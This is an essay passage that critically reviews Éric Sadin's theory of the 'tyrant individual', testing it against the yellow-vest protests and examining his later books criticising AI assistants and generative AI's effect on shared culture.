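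Occhuzzi discusses this under the heading of "legitimate violence", but the page he cites is in Sadin's chapter on permanent ungovernability. That chapter also lists Tahrir Square, Occupy Wall Street, the Indignados in Madrid, the 2019 uprising in Chile and Nuit debout, the nightly assemblies on the Place de la République in Paris in 2016. So Sadin presents the yellow vests as an ungovernable crowd, which is a milder claim than calling them tyrants or fascists. According to Yaccar (2023), Sadin's next book groups the yellow vests with several of the same movements, which began in hope and ended in disappointment.

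Sadin describes the protesters both as wanting a fairer social contract and as tyrant individuals. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a tyrant individual has given up on any social contract. The rebellious spirit he attributes to the French also complicates his explanation. If they have behaved this way since 1789, digital technology explains less of the recent unrest, and if Chileans and Egyptians have done the same, French character explains less of it too.

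### Who they were and what they wanted

The police counted just under 300,000 participants on the first day of the yellow-vest movement, 17 November 2018. The researchers Jean-Yves Dormagen and Geoffrey Pion later estimated that about three million people took part in at least one of its actions.

Social scientists coordinated from Bordeaux surveyed protesters at the roundabouts and marches and published early results from 166 questionnaires that December. The average age was 45, and nearly half had never joined a protest before. Office and service workers were the largest group, and few respondents were managers or professionals. About a third called themselves apolitical or neither left nor right, 64% thought trade unions had no place in the movement, and 81% thought the same of political parties. The sample is small and covers only people willing to answer, but the rejection of parties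 is too large for those limits to explain, and it is the result that best supports Sadin's argument.

The yellow vests' demands fit Sadin's argument less well. A list of 42 demands that circulated at the end of November 2018 included a higher minimum wage, a more progressive income tax and an end to homelessness. The political scientist Samuel Hayat saw in these demands a "moral economy", a shared sense of what the powerful owe to ordinary people. To complain that taxes are unfair, a person must appeal to a standard of fairness that others also hold.

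Many of the participants also had the same problem. ISSF's *France's Yellow Vests*, an essay for an academic forum, quotes the economist Julia Cagé, who called the revolt "a crisis in purchasing power". President Macron had cut housing assistance and abolished the wealth tax, so the richest gained while everyone else's purchasing power stagnated or fell. Other writers stressed geography, which matters when a tax falls on people who need a car to get to work. On either explanation, the protesters' grievances had a common cause and did not coincide by chance.

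Some evidence still supports Sadin. A contributor to the campaign group Attac was struck by how much the yellow vests talked about contempt and respect, and by how they spoke first as individuals. People used to know where they stood in society from their class. Now a person's income, job status, qualifications, sex, origins and address may each suggest a different social position, and people experience inequality as something that happens to them alone. This is very close to Sadin's wounded individual, except that feeling alone with a grievance brought the yellow vests together once they found out how many others felt the same.

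### From Facebook to the roundabout

The movement began online. Priscillia Ludosky, who sold cosmetics, started a petition against fuel prices, and Éric Drouet, a lorry driver, called on Facebook for drivers to block the roads on 17 November. That day people gathered at about 2,000 places. The economist Pierre Boyer and colleagues compared Facebook groups with the map of blockades and found that the blockades also led people in those places to form more local groups. Speech led to action, which led to more speech, and this is roughly the cycle that Sadin says Twitter broke.

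On the roundabouts, people built huts, cooked for one another and kept fires going through the winter. Many described friendships with neighbours they had driven past for years. On Saturdays they marched together in the cities and were tear-gassed together. This counts heavily against reading the movement as another case of collective isolation, since Sadin's theory predicts that they would have stayed at home and posted about their grievances. An essay in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire goes further and claims that most yellow vests rejected liberal individualism because it atomises society, and wanted a society of ties and sharing. That is an opinion, not a survey result, and many protesters presumably just wanted cheaper diesel.

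His account does much better on leadership. He remarks that people now refuse to let anyone speak in their name, and this fits how the yellow vests treated would-be representatives. When eight people declared themselves spokespersons in late November, other yellow vests immediately disowned them. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe invited a delegation on 30 November, but only two people came, and one left almost at once because he could not film the meeting live. Ingrid Levavasseur, a care assistant, tried to form a list for the 2019 European elections but gave up after receiving so much abuse from fellow yellow vests. Another yellow-vest list won about half a percent of the vote.

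The violence is more ambiguous. Gros (2018), in *They'd like anger that was polite and well-mannered*, argued that people had to accept a certain degree of it, and Gallo Lassere and Lavergne (2022), in *Soulèvements Gilets jaunes*, find that rioting played a fundamental role in the movement. Four days after rioters damaged the Arc de Triomphe on 1 December, the government dropped the fuel-tax rise, and on 10 December Macron announced a package worth about ten billion euros. Nobody can say how much the riots contributed to these concessions, but the rioters could reasonably think that rioting had worked, unlike the lone attackers in Sadin's part five, who have no strategy.

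### Assemblies and the citizens' referendum

Some yellow vests tried to solve the problem of representation. In Commercy, a small town in Lorraine, they held daily assemblies and called on other groups to do the same. In January 2019 about 75 local groups sent delegates there to an "assembly of assemblies", and a second one, at Saint-Nazaire in April, drew more than 200 delegations. Delegates carried instructions from their own group, which could recall them. Sadin says an assembly needs this kind of procedure and Twitter lacks it. Only a minority of yellow vests were attracted to it. As the movement shrank, its poorer, more local and more right-wing members tended to care most about staying visible on the roundabout, while others preferred assemblies, marches and campaigning for the RIC.

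The RIC is directly linked to the first of Sadin's grievances. Its best-known advocate, the teacher Étienne Chouard, had become famous online for arguing against the European constitution in 2005. In December 2018 the demand spread quickly through Facebook groups and onto placards. Supporters wanted citizens to be able to propose laws, repeal them, amend the constitution and remove elected officials, so "referendum on everything" is only a slight exaggeration.

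But anyone who campaigns for a referendum accepts, at least in principle, that a majority may overrule them, which a tyrant individual cannot accept. The RIC is therefore the clearest evidence that the movement wanted to repair the common order. Sadin's best reply is that people like referendums because they expect to win, and that voting yes or no lets everyone avoid listening to each other. The abuse that Levavasseur received suggests that some of the movement's supporters would have been bad losers.

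Hayat (2018) places the demand in a longer history of democratic hopes and warns against the assumption of consensus behind it. People in a movement that sets "the citizens" against "the politicians" can forget that citizens also have conflicts with one another, over wages for instance, that no vote will resolve. Sadin worries that people have too little of a common world, while Hayat's concern is nearly the reverse, that they assume they already have one.

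The two are closer on how much has changed. In *Six mois de «gilets jaunes»*, an interview that Confavreux (2019) published for the news site Mediapart, Hayat takes the movement as one sign that a century and a half of politics organised around parties and ideologies is ending. The sociologist François Dubet came to a similar view after the "Bloquons tout" ("Let's block everything") protests of September 2025. In Le Monde's *Le mépris est le carburant émotionnel des populismes* (2025), he argues that the emotion people share in such movements does not give their revolts a political form. His argument supports what Sadin says about protest that never reaches a constructive phase, but it does not depend on the protesters being tyrants, or even isolated, since Dubet describes an emotion they share.

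## Remedies, reception and the later critique of AI

In the conclusion of the 2020 book, Sadin proposes a "politics of testimony" as an answer to protest that never becomes constructive. In Matilla and Horcajo's summary, he starts from the Covid lockdowns, when people stuck at home felt a need to express themselves and could find something online to confirm whatever they already thought. Testimony is a different way of speaking, in which people living in the cruellest conditions describe what happens there and the public learns about hardship it had not seen. A nurse's account of a night on an understaffed ward would be an example. Sadin wants everyone who hopes to restrain hatred to get involved as a citizen and work for fairer conditions in daily life.

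An angry post, like a witness's testimony, is a first-person account of something that hurt, and Sadin fears elsewhere that suffering will count as proof. The difference seems to be that witnesses describe a situation that other people share and that someone could check and change, while tyrant individuals describe an injury and expect others to yield. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves open who has to listen to the witnesses.

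In February 2025, while France hosted a world summit on AI, Sadin tried something close to the idea at a "counter-summit" he organised in Paris. He invited company employees, public servants, journalists and people in cultural jobs to testify. He told the newspaper Libération (2025) that the day was intense and drew a crowd, but that afterwards "le soufflé est retombé" (the soufflé fell flat).

### Public money for local groups

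According to Yaccar, readers of the 2020 book kept asking Sadin what they should do, and he answered in *Faire sécession* (Sadin, 2021), whose subtitle means "a politics of ourselves". He thought the pandemic had confirmed the harm neoliberalism does, and that many people now hoped the welfare state would return and put things right, a hope he doesn't share. Ouellet reports that he also rejects insurrection and considers it an illusion that national sovereignty would solve the problem. In Yaccar's account, he dismisses a universal basic income as alms from a state that behaves like God the Father.

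Sadin wants to "institutionnaliser l'alternatif", which means using public money to support groups that organise part of life for themselves. He told de las Heras that the groups could work in care, education or crafts, with less concern for profit, and that trying another way of life should not take heroism. Ouellet compares the groups to the *zones à défendre*, sites that French activists occupy to block projects such as airports. Sadin also calls for taxes on financial transactions and on the profits of large companies, starting with the digital giants.

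Sadin takes the idea of a "radical democracy" from the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey thought that a public forms when people discover that something affects them all and organise to deal with it, so they can start from a common problem without yet sharing a doctrine. This suits Sadin, who thinks the common doctrines have gone. He concludes that delegating power to elected representatives can no longer be the only way of governing, but he does not propose abolishing elections.

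Sadin's plan needs more delegation than he admits. Somebody has to decide which groups deserve the money, and the groups that get nothing have to accept the decision, which tyrant individuals refuse to do. Javier Milei won Argentina's presidency in November 2023 after campaigning with a chainsaw to symbolize cuts to public spending. Writing in the newspaper *Página/12* just after his victory, Yaccar thought Sadin's diagnosis made more sense in Argentina than his proposal, which sounded like a utopia.

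### Class and the state

Ouellet reviewed the two books together. He writes that one can only agree with the diagnosis, and he aims nearly all his objections at *Faire sécession*. He mainly asks how anyone could rebuild society with individuals who have already left it. Sadin had partly answered this in the interview with de las Heras, where he said that people's bitterness comes from feeling useless and that taking part in common affairs would replace it with joy. On this view, people could join while still bitter, and taking part would cure them. The friendships that yellow vests made on the roundabouts give this some support. But those people turned up without public funding because they already shared a complaint, so they had hardly left society.

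Ouellet also finds no social classes in Sadin's analysis, and asks whether the new groups would rest on goodwill alone, as if no conflict could arise. Occhuzzi makes a similar objection to the 2020 book, where he sees only isolated individuals who happen to meet in the street. Sadin does write about workers in *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), the Spanish edition of his latest book, where he lists delivery riders, app drivers, call-centre staff and the badly paid "click workers" of poorer countries. But he treats them as victims of one system rather than as a class with its own interests and ways of defending those interests.

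His implicit reply comes in the same introduction, where he writes that the multitudes went along with the free-market turn of the 1980s "independientemente de cuáles fueran sus condiciones" (whatever their circumstances). He is describing a mentality that he thinks crosses classes. The reply is weak because a customer can delete a delivery app without losing an income, but a courier who uses the same app cannot.

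Ouellet complains that Sadin's groups depend on public power, which Sadin never analyses because he regards professional politicians as cut off from real society. Ouellet thinks only the nation-state could still stand up to global technology and finance. *Technocritique and its limits* (Sutherland, 2025) quotes a related criticism from 2019 by David Forest, who wrote that Sadin relies on people to conduct their own affairs and so unintentionally ends up close to the anti-political talk of the technology companies. According to Yaccar, Sadin answers that people have spent a century choosing between what comes from below and what comes from the state, and that publicly funded alternatives would break the deadlock. Sadin thus explains how local projects such as a village workshop would be funded, but not how they would restrain companies such as Google.

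Some of the most provocative claims in Ouellet's essay are his own, not Sadin's. Borrowing from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, he argues that liberal social movements and the businesses of Wall Street, Silicon Valley and Hollywood together keep the system in place. He also says institutions that take up victims' demands for recognition are turning society into a gigantic re-education camp. Sadin's case against the tyrant individual doesn't depend on either.

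Occhuzzi disagrees with Sadin most sharply about revolts. He thinks Sadin mentions them only to play them down, when they could be the birth pains of a new kind of society, as the French Revolution was. Whether they are, he says, depends on political struggle. Sadin answers that such movements ended in disappointment. Chile offers evidence for both views. After the 2019 uprising, Chileans voted to replace their constitution and elected a convention to write a new one, which is the constructive phase that Sadin says never comes. But in September 2022, about 62% of voters rejected the draft.

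### A French author with Spanish-speaking readers

A short web search found no French press reviews of *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* from 2020 or 2021, though there may well have been some. L'Échappée's publicity sheet for *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (Sadin, 2025) quotes Roger-Pol Droit of *Le Monde* on Sadin's "sept essais remarquables" since 2009. The 2020 book was the seventh, so Droit probably wrote this after it came out, but he was praising the whole series. L'Échappée also claims that each of Sadin's books has sold more than 15,000 copies, but it may have meant only the books it publishes itself, which do not include *L'Ère de l'individu tyran*.

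His Spanish-speaking readership is much easier to trace. Caja Negra published six of his books between 2017 and 2026, and the French institute in Argentina supported the 2022 translation. That June the newspaper *Clarín* wrote that he filled auditoriums and that students were writing theses on his work, a passage later reprinted by L'Échappée, which sells his books. Sutherland, who has no commercial interest in them, confirms that Spanish-language writers cite Sadin heavily while scholars writing in English seldom discuss him.

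Much of this attention is exposition. Matilla and Horcajo, of the University of Buenos Aires, summarize the book part by part in a journal on crime and society and raise no objections. Reviewers disagree about Sadin's writing. Ouellet finds the prose "prétentieuse et ampoulée" (pretentious and bombastic) and says it becomes really tiring. Ramos Castro (2024), reviewing the Spanish edition of a later book for a Mexican philosophy journal, finds the writing attractive and credits Sadin with a gift for reaching a wide public.

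Sadin returned to Buenos Aires in November 2026. In an interview with *Perfil*, he contrasted Milei's project of an "agentic state" with what he considers the Argentines' greatest quality, their passion for other people. This praise is at odds with his book, which describes people who no longer think they need anyone else. Argentines have the same phones as the French and have lived through worse economic crises, so if they kept that passion, Sadin's theory ought to explain what protected them.

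### *La Vie spectrale*: company without people

Personalised assistants such as Siri, a minor topic in the 2020 book, are central to Sadin's *La Vie spectrale* (2023). According to Ramos Castro, Sadin begins with the ghost of Hamlet's father and argues that people now deal all day with ghosts of another sort, images and voices without bodies. The pandemic made this normal. Sadin again uses the term "collective isolation" and describes a self that "se cree omnipotente" (believes itself omnipotent) and develops as if sheltered. He also coins "promptism" for the habit of reducing human problems to instructions, as people do when typing a request to ChatGPT.

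Sadin's later critique of AI repairs a weakness in his earlier account of isolation, since Facebook users still needed an audience. A system that answers whenever its user types removes that need, so the independence that the 2020 book treated as false becomes slightly more real.

Ramos Castro praises the book overall but objects to how Sadin treats other thinkers. Sadin calls Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism" outdated because companies now monitor the flows of life automatically in real time, and Ramos Castro doesn't see why such monitoring should no longer count as surveillance. He also complains that Sadin names too many kinds of capitalism. This book alone has capitalisms of devouring, of the fixing of bodies and of hyper-personalisation, and readers can't tell whether these are different things or one thing under several names. The 2020 book had already introduced capitalisms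 of "catharsis" and "the administration of well-being".

Sadin also devoted half of the subtitle to the metaverse, the immersive virtual worlds that Meta was promoting at the time and that most people still don't use. Sutherland complains that Sadin accepts the industry's boasts uncritically despite his contempt for it. Sutherland is writing about Sadin's books from 2013 to 2018, but the metaverse illustrates his complaint as well as any example in them.

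### *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*: culture for one person

Sadin opens *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, published in October 2025, with a fable. Nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders and competing with one another, until some of them invent machines to sing for them. The others are delighted and stop practising. For Sadin, people did the same after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and machines began to take over tasks that had called on human intellect and creativity.

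The tyrant individual is still recognisable in this book. Sadin describes a self-sufficient being who emerged around 2000, wrongly convinced of growing more autonomous, and who became more fully formed with the smartphone. Such people imagine their powers have grown while they become the playthings of systems that serve private interests. The tyrants of 2020 felt betrayed, but the nightingales have no grievance and give up their gifts because the nest is comfortable. Sadin has moved much of the blame from those who broke promises to those who like convenience.

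Sadin has also changed his historical explanation. In 2020 he blamed the liberal individualism of Locke. He now blames the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, together with two centuries in which people let machines take over their skills in return for comfort. Sutherland had already noticed that Sadin kept finding new origins and turning points in his older books, which made it hard to tell which of them mattered. Mill is also a poor target, because he wrote in *On Liberty* that people who let the world choose their plan of life need no faculty except ape-like imitation, which is very nearly Sadin's own complaint about AI.

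The clearest addition to the 2020 argument, in which each person had a private truth, is that each would also have a private culture. Sadin predicted in Libération that people will eventually generate novels, series and songs to suit their own tastes, a "self littérature" and a "self cinéma". He thinks this would reverse art, which used to mean taking an interest in another person's singularity. He says a society needs "des référents communs" (common points of reference) as well as common principles, or people stop understanding one another and violence becomes more likely.

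This is a good extension of the idea of a common world, but so far it is mostly a prediction. Strangers can still stream the same AI-generated music that Sadin says is flooding Spotify. He also cites the AI video of Trump and Netanyahu enjoying a Gaza turned into a riviera as a case of private fantasies entering the collective imagination. But Trump posted that video himself and people around the world argued about it, so it became an ugly but common point of reference.

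Sadin's account of the technology is weaker. He told Libération that these systems pick the word that most often followed the previous one in past usage, and so tend to repeat what people have already said. This describes an old phone's autocomplete better than ChatGPT. Current models take account of all the text they are given, and developers also train them on whether their answers succeed, so they can reach results that nobody had written down before. His worry about private culture doesn't depend on this claim, since a machine that wrote brilliant novels for one reader would isolate that reader more than a machine that wrote dull ones.

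### Determinism and nostalgia

In *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, a blog post on *Le Désert*, Besonías (2026) finds "un cierto determinismo" ("a certain determinism") in Sadin's view of the structures that shape people's lives. He says this view reduces people to passive victims. He adds that Sadin forgets what technical progress did for medicine, food and work. Without it, he writes, a thinker from a working-class family might be working twelve hours a day in a mine.

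Sadin has a good answer to the criticism that he treats people as passive victims, because he insists that users are responsible. In *Libération* he rejected the fashionable term "technofascism", arguing that no single authority is imposing AI on anyone. He described a coalition of technology firms looking for profit, politicians who see digital innovation as the future of capitalism, companies and public bodies that want to cut costs, and billions of individuals who enjoy the convenience and distraction. He told *Perfil* that nobody can be an anticapitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. In *La Nación* the same month, he attacked a generation of adults who abandon their children to generative AI. Holding users responsible is hard on an employee whose boss requires the software.

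The charge of determinism fits *El desierto de nosotros mismos* better. Sadin writes there that once people start to shed some of their attributes, "el proceso se vuelve irreversible" (the process becomes irreversible), except among a few determined individuals or groups at the margins. The moral of his fable is that nightingales, and probably all living things, will always prefer the nest. This is determinism about human nature more than about machines, and he offers little evidence for it. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants saw more of others, which suggests that at least some habits come back quickly. The 2020 book is less open to the objection, because there the political grievance comes before the phone. Sutherland is wary of the word "determinism", which he thinks scholars often use to mark their own academic position, and he points out that Sadin believes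 firmly in human freedom.

Sutherland criticises Sadin's 2013–2018 books for measuring technology against an ideal of complete human autonomy that nobody has ever attained. Any tool falls short of that standard, which makes it hard to say what is especially bad about AI. Sutherland notes that Sadin himself, in *Surveillance globale*, had called it naive to appeal to a pure humanity that history has corrupted. In *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, a warm review of *Le Désert* published by À contretemps in January 2026, Sébastien Navarro has a similar reservation, that Sadin sometimes idealises a humanist past. He recalls that some teachers in the old French schools had pupils drill with rulers in place of rifles.

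Navarro also suspects that Sadin no longer really believes in his own remedies. *Le Désert* ends with seven demands and seven types of action, and Sadin told *Libération* in October 2025 that people had two or three years left to make themselves heard. He calls regulation a great illusion, yet Verdú (2026) reports in *Eric Sadin*, a profile for *El País*, that he thinks AI should have been banned. Only a state could enforce a ban, and a state able to do that could presumably also regulate AI.
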